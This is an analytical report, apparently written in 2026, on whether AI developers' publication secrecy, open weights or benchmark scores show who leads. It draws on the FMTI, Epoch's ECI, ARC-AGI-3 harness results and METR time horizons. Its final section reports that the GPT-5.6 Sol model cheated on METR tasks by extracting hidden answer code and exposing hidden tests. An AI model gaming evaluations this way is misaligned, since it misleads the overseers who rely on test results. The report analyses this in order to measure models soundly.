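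If the account of a six-month embargo is right, the delay is long by the standards of this industry. The top score on the ECI rises by 14 to 15 points a year, or about 7 in six months, which is far more than usually separates one record-holder from the next. At the median pace, the top place would change hands three or four times before an embargoed paper came out. The best open-weight models, which are about four months behind the closed ones, would already have matched what the company could do when the embargo began. But the 7-point rise reflects progress across the whole field, so it doesn't show how much any one embargoed method improves a model. Most papers probably describe something that contributes little or nothing to a model's score.

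The invented example predicts a waiting period, since its company publishes each method once the remaining lead is short enough. But the right wait depends on the lead. With the example's numbers, six months suits a method that is about 9.3 months ahead, but is needlessly long for one that is four months ahead and much too short for one that is 20 months ahead, which would still cost 42 to publish after the embargo ended. A company that wanted to protect its best work would therefore need some way to stop individual papers, and requiring researchers to convince several people could provide it. This is an inference from the reported rules, and none of the scientists is reported to have described the policy this way.

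The reluctance to publish unflattering comparisons has little to do with a lead in capability. A paper that shows Gemini doing worse than a rival's model gives competitors nothing they can build, but it may put customers off. Google can withhold such a paper at little risk because outsiders don't know the study exists, which is the condition Dye described in 1985. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, also citing the Financial Times, adds that the company held back work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. Neither half of the theory accounts for that, because a firm would normally be glad to publish bad news about a competitor. At least part of what Google DeepMind withheld is therefore not evidence of how far ahead it was.

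Critics of the rules worried more about science than about rankings. Anita Schjøll Abildgaard runs Iris.ai, a Norwegian startup that makes AI tools for research. In The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025), she doubted that DeepMind would now release something as important as AlphaFold so readily. AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins, so it is not the most obvious kind of work to fall under the reported embargo, which covered generative AI papers of strategic value. The general vetting might still hold back similar work, particularly if it had commercial uses.

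### What AI startups publish

A case study of one company can't show how common withholding is. The widest count of how little AI companies have recently published is *Negligible participation in the scientific literature of AI unicorn startups*, a preprint that Quentin Loisel, Alejandro Sandoval-Lentisco and John Ioannidis posted on bioRxiv in July 2026. It has not been peer reviewed. Ioannidis, who studies the reliability of research at Stanford University, coined the term "stealth research" for companies that make scientific claims without publishing the evidence. His example was Theranos, a blood-testing startup once valued at $9 billion. No peer-reviewed paper ever validated its technology, and the company turned out to be a fraud.

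The three researchers studied 317 AI companies that had been valued at more than $1 billion while private, from 1998 to 2025. They counted a publication only if someone at the company was its first or last author, which usually means the person did most of the work or directed it. Grasso reports that this left 2,077 publications, 688 of them preprints. According to Herald Business, 166 of the 317 companies (52.4%) had led none. In 2025 the group led about 950 of the world's 919,486 AI papers, or roughly one in a thousand.

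The 16 most prolific companies produced 59.9% of the group's papers and received 92% of its citations. OpenAI had 39.4% of all citations, followed by Megvii, a Chinese facial-recognition company, with 26.6%, and Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets for other developers, with 6.9%. People who discussed the preprint online reported that Anthropic came seventh on its citation chart, behind the self-driving car companies Waymo and Momenta and the Japanese company Preferred Networks.

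This list is a poor guide to which company has the best language model. Megvii has more papers with over 200 citations than OpenAI, 53 to 30, but isn't a contender for the top of the ECI. Anthropic has repeatedly topped the ECI but ranks seventh on this list. Those who believe that leaders withhold research could cite Anthropic as the best example, given its policy on capabilities research. But Anthropic is a young company and catalogues of papers tend to miss its work, and either could explain its low rank without any secrecy.

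OpenAI seems at first to fit the theory less well, because it ranks first in the study. It probably does so because the study adds up citations over many years, and some of OpenAI's most influential papers date from before it stopped explaining how it made its best models. Its current output seems to come from very few people. It has about 4,500 employees, but only eight of its researchers have five or more papers that meet the study's criteria.

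In the preprint, the correlation between a company's valuation and the number of papers it has led is 0.017. That is practically zero on a scale from −1 to 1, and with 317 companies the margin of error is about 0.11 in either direction. The correlation should be clearly positive if the best companies publish most and investors recognise the best companies, and perhaps negative if the best companies hide their work. The data support neither prediction. The researchers conclude that investors almost entirely ignore a company's academic record and rely on private information or other criteria.

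However, valuation is a poor proxy for capability. The sample includes companies that make driverless cars, drugs and office software, many of which build their products on models bought from other companies. Such a company may be worth several billion dollars and have no training method to hide. Most of the 166 are more naturally explained as having nothing to publish than as protecting something valuable, and under the theory itself, not publishing is uninformative when many companies have nothing to publish.

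The sample also excludes Google and Meta, which are not startups but are two of the companies whose publication habits matter most. The study doesn't count blog posts or technical reports issued outside academic channels, where many AI companies now announce their work. Grasso writes that staff at Hugging Face call this the "blogification" of research. The researchers note that they would have missed papers whose authors did not disclose where they worked, and anything that circulated only inside a company. A measure of everything a company discloses, such as the Foundation Model Transparency Index (FMTI), would suit the question better than a count of papers.

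The count also doesn't show that AI companies are unusually secretive. In an earlier study of highly valued health startups, Ioannidis and colleagues found that only 34 of the startups' 425 papers in the medical database PubMed were highly cited, as MedCity News reported. Startups that had since gone public or been sold did only slightly better, with 47 of 413. Startups with little published science are common in both fields, and health startups are not racing to train the largest model. It isn't clear that AI startups are publishing less than before, either. If the 950 papers from 2025 and the 2,077 from the whole period were counted using the same definition, nearly half of all the papers these companies have led appeared in 2025. This is partly because many of the companies are young and there are now more of them, but it doesn't look like a general retreat from publishing.

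Grasso adds that the Chinese companies in the sample publish more steadily than the American ones, whose main laboratories tend to withhold the details of their best models. The best American models have been ahead of the best Chinese ones, so the difference is in the direction the theory predicts. But the same difference would appear if Chinese companies had other reasons to publish, and a comparison between two countries can't separate the explanations.

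### Google's position after the rules

If withholding research were a sign of leadership, Google DeepMind should have led after it tightened its publication rules, and for a while it did. Nolan writes in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (2026) that the Gemini 3 model outperformed all its rivals in late 2025. OpenAI declared a "code red", an internal emergency in which it set other work aside to catch up. Sebastian Mallaby told Axios, in *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026), that the big surprise was how effectively Google and its AI chief, Demis Hassabis, had "counterpunched".

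By August 2026 the position had reversed. Google had announced Gemini 3.5 Pro in May and had since missed three release deadlines for it. Micah Hill-Smith, chief executive of Artificial Analysis, told Nolan that Google's strongest released model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, ranked behind models from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and one or two Chinese companies on his firm's index. The comparison covers only released models. Google said 3.5 Pro was in testing, and outsiders could not know how good it was, although the repeated delays do not obviously suggest a hidden lead.

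There is no report that Google DeepMind relaxed its rules in between. If the rules stayed the same, the company held both first place and roughly sixth place within a year under one publication policy, and nobody could have told its rank from that policy. The policy also doesn't distinguish Google from OpenAI and Anthropic, which withhold methods too. When the leaders and a company that trails them all withhold methods, an outsider can infer at most that each company thinks it has something worth protecting.

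A defender of the view can reply that a company can lead in one method without leading overall. Google could have been behind overall in August 2026 and still have known better than anyone how to train a small model cheaply, for example, and it would have had good reason to keep that quiet. This reply is sound, and the invented example above, which concerns a lead on one method, works just as well for a company in sixth place. But the reply also means that outsiders can't infer where a company stands overall from what it withholds, which is the inference they want to make.

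The order of events also allows the opposite reading, that companies restrict publication because they are losing ground. Google declared a code red in late 2022, after OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and by the time of the 2025 rules investors worried that it had given up its early lead. On that reading, Google published the Transformer when it felt safe and became less open once a competitor had built a business on it. Publishing had become riskier because the race was close, whether or not Google was in front.

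None of this shows that the rules caused Google to fall behind. Three engineers who spoke anonymously to Nolan blamed the delays to 3.5 Pro on Google's failure to prioritize coding. One traced this to the summer of 2025, when the company was preoccupied with protecting its search traffic and beating OpenAI at chat. Google acknowledged that it needed to improve at coding and at agentic work, in which a model carries out a long task by itself. Its misjudgment of which skill would matter most is enough to explain why it fell behind, without any effect from publication policy.

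The rules could have done harm indirectly, by driving researchers away. Zeki Data, a British firm that tracks technical staff from public information, gave Nolan figures on 20,900 people at ten companies. In the second quarter of 2023, Google DeepMind hired about 12 researchers and advanced engineers for each one who left; by the third quarter of 2026, it hired about two. In 2022–23 it made 49% of all such hires in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, but three years later it made only 18.6% of them. Zeki's founder, Tom Hurd, said the decline coincided with the tighter publication rules, and the firm's researchers think the rules may have weakened one of the company's main attractions for scientists.

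The data show only that the decline coincided with the rules. The decline is measured from early 2023, two years before the Financial Times reported the rules, and Nolan gives only the first and last values of the ratio, so it is unclear whether it fell faster after the change. Current and former staff gave her other reasons for the departures, including large cash offers from Meta and Microsoft, shares in OpenAI and Anthropic before those companies go public, low morale, and frustration at being behind. Google DeepMind had also shifted from open-ended science to products over the same years, and scientists who disliked the embargo probably disliked that too.

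Of those who left Google DeepMind in the 12 months before August 2026, 25% joined Anthropic and 14% joined OpenAI. A researcher who left mainly to publish freely would probably not choose either company, at least for work on capabilities. Safety researchers may be an exception, because Anthropic has committed to publishing their work. Hurd also described research-minded people leaving to start companies where they can set their own rules. Publication policy may have mattered more to them.

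The breakdown by field is also suggestive. People who worked on large language models and systems that combine text with images or sound made up 19.2% of leavers but only 15.6% of joiners, while Google DeepMind gained ground in robotics and in machine learning for science. The reported embargo applied to generative AI, so its effects should be strongest in the first group. But rivals also pay the most for those people, and the figures don't show whether researchers left because of the rules or for more money. Zeki calls the difference a net loss, but it is a difference in shares. If about two people joined for every one who left, the company still gained specialists in language models.

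People who change employers take what they know with them. In June 2026 Noam Shazeer, a co-leader of the Gemini project and a co-author of the Transformer paper, moved to OpenAI. Contracts may stop him from passing on documents, but he can't forget which approaches worked and which wasted a year. An embargo on papers doesn't stop that knowledge from spreading, so a company that withholds a method may keep its lead for a shorter time than it expects.

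## The view that openness marks a developer that is behind

Some people treat openness, by which they usually mean releasing a model's weights, as a sign that a developer is behind. They reason that leaders withhold their methods because rivals could use them to catch up, so a company that publishes freely may have nothing worth protecting.

The argument starts from the premise that a developer that is behind has little to lose by being open. In the invented example above, a company with no lead on a method loses nothing by publishing it. The same is largely true of releasing weights, since a rival that already has a better model gains little from a copy of a worse one.

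A developer that is behind can also gain from openness. Many people who would never pay for the second-best model will download it if it is free, and some of them will find its faults or build software around it. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, made this case in his July 2024 essay "Open Source AI is the Path Forward". According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), he argued that outside scrutiny would make models safer and that the wider AI community would help to improve Meta's models.

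The last premise is that open-weight models limit what the leader can charge. Anyone with enough chips can run an open-weight model, so hosting companies compete to offer it, and its price falls towards the cost of running it. The leader can then charge extra only for what its own model does better. If all three premises hold, the most open developers should be behind the frontier, and a developer that catches up should become less open.

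The first premise is the weakest. Meta earns its money from advertising and can afford to give a model away, but a startup whose only product is its model loses paying customers when it publishes the weights. A follower may also have one excellent idea that the leader lacks, and publishing it would help the leader improve.

### How far open-weight models lag

Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have lagged closed models by an average of four months, and Epoch AI puts the corresponding gap in capability at 8 points on the ECI. The lag is the time since closed models first reached the level that open models have now. The gap in points compares the best model of each kind on the same date.

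Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that Moonshot released on 20 April 2026, shows how the two measures differ. It scored 151.6. The first closed model to score that high was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, five months earlier. The best closed model available that day, GPT-5.4 Pro, was 6 points ahead. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro and the gap grew to almost 8 points, while the lag in months stayed the same. (These scores come from an earlier edition of the index than the 161.7 given above for GPT-5.5 Pro.)

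At the recent pace of 14 to 15 points a year, 8 points is nearly seven months of progress. Open developers have recently been four months behind, but they may therefore need longer than that to match today's best closed model. The lag could also be larger in practice than on the index, because some followers train on the outputs of stronger models. Epoch warns that models trained this way may do better on benchmarks than on other work.

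The figures support the view for models, but they are weaker evidence about companies, because a company can open one model and close another. OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which scored 140.8, on 5 August 2025. Two days later it released the closed GPT-5, which scored 150.0. Google published the weights of Gemma 3 27B in March 2025, less than two weeks before it released the closed Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 14 points higher. Both companies' open models scored well below their best, so anyone who judged either company by its open model would have badly underestimated it.

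### How knowledge reaches followers

Four months is a short lag for companies with far fewer chips. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch AI. Followers stay close partly because of what economists call spillovers, knowledge that competitors gain without paying for the original research.

Researchers talk to each other and change employers, and they can reconstruct a method from public hints. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release, despite limited public information. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model (one trained to work through a problem at length before answering), several developers followed within months, sometimes with several times less training compute. Once a company sells a product, its rivals know that it can be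 built and roughly what it looks like, even if the company publishes nothing about its method.

Followers can also learn from a stronger model itself by training their own model on its answers, which is usually called distillation. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude. Distillation does not take much data, since about 4 billion tokens, or word fragments, are enough to distil DeepSeek's R1 model. Epoch thinks MiniMax may have got 100 billion from Claude.

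Smaller models distilled from R1 show the limits of the technique. R1, which uses 37 billion parameters at a time, scored 71.5% on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. A distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 62.1%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8%. Epoch's weak guess is that distillation shrinks a tenfold compute gap severalfold but does not close it. A leader can also guard against distillation by keeping its strongest model in-house or selling it only to selected customers, which would do more than leaving the method out of a technical report.

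Spillovers limit a lead without removing it. If a follower learns the leader's method on the day of release but needs three months for a training run, Epoch's illustrative figure, the leader gains about 3.6 points in that time at the recent pace. If the follower also needs three months to work out the method, it trails by about 7 points, and the gap stays that size as long as it copies every advance with the same delay. The measured lag is four months, which would leave barely one month to work out the method, so the best open developers probably start on the same ideas before the leader releases its model.

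Leaders also learn from followers. Epoch points out that big laboratories still follow the academic literature, which fits poorly with the OpenAI researcher's remark that people at the leading companies hardly read conference papers. Some methods, such as the Transformer, save more compute in larger training runs, so a leader may gain more from a follower's published idea than the follower did. A small company that thinks it has found such a method therefore has a good reason not to publish it, even if the company is behind.

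### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Weights are only one part of openness, and the Foundation Model Transparency Index (FMTI) measures disclosure more broadly. Its third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, each worth one point. Of these, 34 concern what went into the company's flagship model, such as data, compute and cost, 30 concern the model and its tests, and 36 concern its use after release. Only one of the 100 concerns whether the weights are open.

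Two members of the team scored each company separately and agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 decisions. The companies could then respond, which raised their scores by almost 10 points on average and AI21 Labs' by 19. Seven of the 13 companies wrote their own reports on the indicators. For the other six, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI, the researchers searched for public information with help from an AI agent. A high score therefore partly reflects how much work a company put into the exercise.

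IBM scored 95, the highest score in any edition, followed by the business-software company Writer with 72 and AI21 Labs with 66. Most of the well-known developers scored between 26 and 46. Meta scored 31, and the French developer Mistral scored 18. xAI and the image company Midjourney tied for last with 14.

The mean score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40.69 in 2025 (40 in the paper's abstract). This is poor evidence that companies became more secretive, because the researchers rewrote the test. They kept only nine of the 100 indicators unchanged, introduced 55 new ones, and deliberately raised the standard for several others. They also added DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's own summary, gives DeepSeek 32 and Alibaba 26. The four new companies average 21.5, and without them the 2025 mean would be 49.

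Some of the decline is real, though. AI21 Labs disclosed in 2024 that it used 6 × 10^23 FLOP to train its model, but did not disclose the equivalent figure in 2025. Only seven of the 23 companies the researchers approached agreed to write a report, compared with 14 of 19 the year before.

The five developers with open-weight flagships scored an average of 50, compared with 35 for the eight with closed ones. IBM and AI21 Labs account for the whole difference, since the other three, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, averaged 30. Only IBM released code that would let others train and run its model, and Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba did not disclose how much compute their final training runs took.

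IBM's customer base is a simpler explanation for its score than its rank in capability. IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs all sell mainly to other businesses, which take on legal and commercial risk when they build on a model and want to know what is in it. Wan and colleagues suggest this as a reason for the pattern, but it isn't enough to explain it, since Amazon also sells mainly to businesses and scored 39.

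### Comparing disclosure with capability

If openness marks a developer that is behind, companies with high FMTI scores should have low ECI scores. To allow a test of this, the table pairs the two scores for eight flagship models. The pairing and the calculations that follow are original to this report, and neither Stanford nor Epoch has checked them. The last column counts only the points for data acquisition, data properties, compute and model information, which come closest to measuring how much a company discloses about its method.

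| Developer and model | Weights | FMTI score (rank) | ECI score (rank) | Method points, out of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | Closed | 46 (1) | 143.4 (3) | 4 |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Closed | 41 (2) | 146.7 (2) | 5 |
| OpenAI, o3 | Closed | 35 (3) | 147.3 (1) | 1 |
| DeepSeek, R1 | Open | 32 (4) | 139.9 (4) | 10 |
| Meta, Llama 4 Maverick | Open | 31 (5) | 133.1 (8) | 10 |
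| Alibaba, Qwen3-235B | Open | 26 (6) | 139.7 (5) | 7 |
| Mistral, Medium 3 | Closed | 18 (7) | 135.4 (7) | 0 |
| xAI, Grok 3 | Closed | 14 (8) | 139.2 (6) | 1 |

Spearman's rank correlation summarises how well two rankings agree, from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. If d is the difference between a developer's two ranks and n is the number of developers, the correlation is 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)). Here the squared differences add up to 22, so it is 1 − 132/504, or 0.74. The developers that disclosed more had the better models, which is the opposite of what the view predicts. (One passage in the FMTI paper gives Anthropic 43 and Meta 28. Those scores don't fit the published mean, and using them would leave every rank unchanged.)

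Eight cases is a very small sample, and if disclosure and capability were unrelated, chance would produce a correlation this far from zero about one time in 20. DeepSeek, Alibaba and xAI are less than a point apart on the ECI, well within the margin of error, and reordering them could lower the correlation to 0.55.

The companies missing from the comparison matter more. It leaves out Midjourney, which makes images, and Amazon, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, because they have no matching ECI score. IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs have the three highest FMTI scores, and they are unlikely to have had leading models. IBM put the total cost of its Granite 3 8B model at $10 million. If all three ranked below Meta on capability, the correlation across 11 developers would be about −0.3, whatever their order among themselves. The sign of the correlation therefore depends on which companies are in the sample,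 and the overall FMTI score cannot be used to tell who is ahead.

Unlike the total, the method points have a correlation with the ECI of only −0.11, which is too weak to show a relationship among eight companies. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI rank high among the eight mostly because of their policies on use, safeguards and similar matters. Wan and colleagues observe that large companies have the staff to write such policies, but are more guarded than smaller ones about how they build their models. A company's resources could therefore raise both its FMTI score and its ECI score, without either causing the other.

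The column on weights fits the view better. The top three models are all closed, and the three open models rank fourth, fifth and eighth. But Mistral and xAI kept their flagship models closed and still rank below DeepSeek and Alibaba.

### DeepSeek, Meta and xAI

The next table covers three developers over a longer period, because a single year can't show whether developers become less open as they catch up. It shows how far each model was behind the best one available at the time, calculated from the same edition of Epoch AI's scores.

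| Model | Release | Terms | ECI points behind the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | Open weights, restricted use | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek, R1 | January 2025 | Open weights, unrestricted | 3.0 |
| xAI, Grok 3 | February 2025 | Closed | 3.7 |
| Meta, Llama 4 Maverick | April 2025 | Open weights, restricted use | 11.9 |
| xAI, Grok 4 | July 2025 | Closed | 0.7 |
| DeepSeek, V3.2 | December 2025 | Open weights, unrestricted | 7.0 |
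| Meta, Muse Spark | April 2026 | Closed | 2.6 |

DeepSeek is the best example of an open follower. It has published original methods, including MLA, which reduces the memory a model needs while running, and GRPO, a technique for training models to reason. It ranked third on compute disclosure in the FMTI, behind IBM and Writer, because it disclosed its hardware, how long the final training run took and how it divided computing among teams. But it disclosed little about what happened after release, scoring zero in four of the six main categories on a model's use.

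Both DeepSeek models in the table were behind, as the view predicts. But R1 came out only about six weeks after o1 and scored 3 points lower. Epoch estimates that R1 used roughly a tenth of o1's training compute, although the figure for o1 is speculative. Anyone who took R1's openness as a sign that DeepSeek was weak would have missed how close R1 was to o1. By December the gap had more than doubled, but the licence terms were the same, so nobody could have told from them that DeepSeek was falling further behind.

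R1 also influenced other companies. Several Chinese developers released open-weight models after it, and Baidu, which had been committed to closed models, opened ERNIE 4.5 and cited DeepSeek as a reason. A company that opens its model because a rival did has not necessarily fallen further behind.

Meta's history fits the argument less well. When Zuckerberg published his essay in July 2024, Llama 3.1 405B was within a point of the best model and slightly ahead of OpenAI's May version of GPT-4o. Meta was still open nine months later, when Llama 4 Maverick was 12 points behind the best model. If weakness made companies more open, Meta should have disclosed more as it fell behind, but its FMTI score dropped from 60 to 31. Of the six companies that appear in all three editions of the index, Meta had the highest score in 2023 and the lowest in 2025. The new indicators explain part of that drop,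 though they applied to all six companies.

Meta then moved towards closed models. Epoch describes reports that the company had discussed dropping Llama 4 Behemoth, a planned open-weight model, in favour of a closed one. In April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark without its weights. By then it had closed most of the capability gap, though the gap was probably wider on Epoch's later scores. If openness marks a developer that is behind, we would expect a follower to close its models as it catches up. But we would also expect Meta to do this if it had spent so much on researchers and chips that it now wanted to sell the result. The company said it would eventually offer open versions of its new models, and it later released Muse Glimmer with open weights. This looks more like OpenAI's practice with gpt-oss than a return to Meta's 2024 policy.

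xAI shows that a developer can be secretive without leading. It got one of the 34 FMTI points for data, compute and other inputs. Its Grok 3 nevertheless scored slightly lower than R1, though Epoch estimates that xAI used a hundred times as much compute to train it. Much of that difference probably comes from R1's training in reasoning, which made models far more capable for their cost. Even so, a rival would not have gained much in early 2025 by copying xAI's recipe. Five months later Grok 4 was less than a point behind the best model. xAI had been just as closed when it was further away, so its secrecy could not have alerted anyone to the improvement.

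### How much each tells an outsider

Open weights are fairly good evidence that a developer does not have the best released model. In mid-2025, none of the five open developers in the FMTI had one of the three best models, assuming that the five companies without a matching ECI score were not among the leaders. An outsider who knew nothing else would have given each of the 13 companies a 23% chance of being in the top three, and should have lowered this almost to zero on learning that the company's flagship was open. Some chance should have remained because Llama 3.1 405B, an open model, was second on the ECI a year earlier. Openness also indicates very little about how far behind a developer is, since the open models in the table above were 1 to 12 points behind.

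A closed model is weaker evidence of a developer's position than an open one. Eight of the 13 companies kept their flagships closed, including all of the top three, so learning that a model was closed should have raised the estimated chance that its developer was in the top three only from 23% to 38%. Companies that are behind often keep their models closed too, because a company that sells access to its model has a reason to withhold the weights whether or not it is leading. Alibaba gave away Qwen3 in 2025, but a year later it released Qwen 3.6 Plus as a paid service without the weights, when that model was almost 9 points behind the best one.

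## The view that released models and test scores show enough

A company that keeps its weights private still sells access to its model, and customers can test the model without knowing how the company trained it. Some people therefore think outsiders can ignore what developers publish and compare the models on sale.

Developers spend heavily on training models and recover the money by selling access to them. Once a model is on sale, rivals, customers and independent testers can all give it the same tasks. A company can keep its training method secret, but it can't sell a strong model without revealing that it is strong. Delaying a release also loses sales, because today's best model will probably be surpassed within a few months.

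The frequent changes at the top of the ECI support this view. According to The Decoder, after GPT-4 lost first place in February 2024, the longest any model led up to June 2026 was just over three months, by OpenAI's o1, and the median was about seven weeks. Outsiders could follow every change without reading a research paper, because each new leader was a model that people could use. The 17 changes in that period count models rather than companies, though, so a developer that overtakes its own leading model adds to the total. Some changes may also reflect measurement error, because successive leaders can be less than a point apart.

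Test scores also show which country leads in capability, while citation counts can mislead. China comes first in most counts of AI research, but every model that has topped the ECI since 2023 came from the United States, according to Epoch AI. Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. At the recent pace, seven months corresponds to 8 or 9 points, which is more than the six-point width of a typical ECI interval. Scores can therefore separate the two countries fairly well, but the gaps between the leading American developers are usually much smaller.

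### How the test setup changes the score

A language model only turns text into more text. To test one on a game or a programming task, testers need software, called a harness, that describes each new situation to the model, carries out the action given in its reply and controls how much of the earlier exchange stays in its input. The same model can get very different scores in different harnesses.

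The clearest example is GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation. Players get no instructions and have to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. Humans can solve all of the games, and the score depends partly on how many actions a model needs compared with human players. In the foundation's standard harness, a model can carry forward only the notes it writes for itself. The foundation also ran Astra in a harness called the Provider Adapter, which uses memory features that OpenAI built for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses the record of play when it grows too long. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results and the cost of each run.

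| Reasoning effort | Standard harness, score | Provider Adapter, score | Standard harness, cost | Provider Adapter, cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

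The harness affected Astra's score more than the effort setting did. Astra scored 34 points higher in the adapter with no reasoning effort than in the standard harness with maximum effort, and the run cost less.

OpenAI had found the likely reason two months before Astra's release, while investigating poor scores by an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. It also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness. With both settings changed, it scored 38.3% and produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI ran that comparison and had an interest in the result, but ARC Prize's runs of Astra later showed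 a large effect in the same direction.

OpenAI concludes that testers should use the settings its products use. ARC Prize reports both results because it thinks they measure different things. The standard harness compares models under the same minimal conditions, and the adapter measures how well a model performs with the features its developer designed for it. The standard harness looks fairer for ranking developers, but identical conditions can still favour one company if its rival trained a model to depend on reasoning that the harness discards. If another developer's model scored 70% in the standard harness and 90% in its own adapter, it would rank ahead of Astra on one measure and behind on the other, and neither ranking would be wrong.

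News reports often left out the harness. Many compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, though only Sol's score came from the standard harness. The Next Web admitted in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own launch coverage had made this comparison. On the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%. That is still a large improvement in a few months, so in this case the error exaggerated the gain but did not change which model scored higher.

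An index such as the ECI combines many benchmarks, which limits how much any one harness can distort the score. It can't remove a bias that recurs across benchmarks, and OpenAI says it had previously traced low scores on a public benchmark to discarded reasoning.

### Developers' own results

Developers can choose a flattering number from among true ones, so they rarely need to invent one. OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra gives a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 in its opening summary. ARC Prize measured that score independently, but it had also measured a score of 62.7%.

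The programmer Simon Willison observed that Astra appeared to beat Anthropic's Fable on most of the benchmarks OpenAI reported. But Epoch AI separately found that Astra trailed Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering, a more useful result for a customer who wanted a programming assistant. Willison also pointed out that Fable 5 had no published ARC-AGI-3 score when Astra launched, so nobody could compare the two companies' flagships on that test.

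OpenAI reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of attacks on software, and 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. Scores this high show that a model is strong, but they leave little or no room for a better model to score higher. Epoch AI says benchmarks tend to reach this point within one to three years, so it keeps adding new ones to the ECI. It added seven in July 2026 (*The Epoch Brief*, 2026). It had also just launched MirrorCode, in which a model may work alone for weeks to rebuild real programs from scratch. The best score was 56%. Adding benchmarks lets Epoch keep ranking new models, but a record set soon after it changes the mix is partly a result of which tests it chose.

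### METR's time horizons

METR, a nonprofit, measures models by the length of the tasks they can complete. OpenAI and Anthropic have competed for the highest score, according to The Indian Express's *How do you measure an AI boom?*, and investors and researchers study METR's chart closely. METR accepts free computing credits from the major developers but no money.

For *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR hires specialists in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt more than a hundred tasks and records how long they take. It then runs a model six times on each task and fits a curve that relates the model's success to the time a person needs. The predicted chance of success is 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β), where t is the time a person needs, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β determines how fast success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance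 is 50%. A two-hour horizon therefore describes the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the model can work by itself.

The estimate becomes unstable once a model can do nearly every task in the test. Suppose β is 1 and the ten longest tasks each take a person 16 hours. A model with a 32-hour horizon should solve about seven of them, and a model with a 64-hour horizon should solve eight, so one extra success would double the estimate. *How to game the METR plot* similarly argues that a new model will almost certainly continue METR's exponential trend if it solves just one more task than its predecessor.

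METR warns that values above 16 hours were unreliable with the set of tasks it used until late 2026. Estimates below 16 hours also have wide confidence intervals. The journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, noted that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. The estimate for the previous leader, GPT-5.2, was half as long and falls inside that interval. David Rein, who works at METR, called the measurement "extremely noisy" and urged people to take that warning literally.

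GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same basic harness. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another it put code in its trial submissions that revealed the hidden tests. METR (2026) calculated the model's horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
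| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that at 11.3 hours, Sol was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. At 270 hours, it would have been far ahead of both. METR's standard rule probably gives too low a figure, since a model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly. Counting every cheat as a success is worse, because the model never showed that it could do the work. The two rules give results that differ by a factor of 24, and METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement.

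METR still concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks. It based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared with it, so an outside tester had to rely partly on the developer's own numbers to compare a model that anyone could soon buy with existing ones.

METR also measures only some models. It says outsiders should not treat its results as a complete record of the most capable ones, and that a measurement takes at least one to two weeks. In early September 2026 it still had not published a time horizon for GPT-5.5, although GPT-5.5 Pro had set an ECI record in April.

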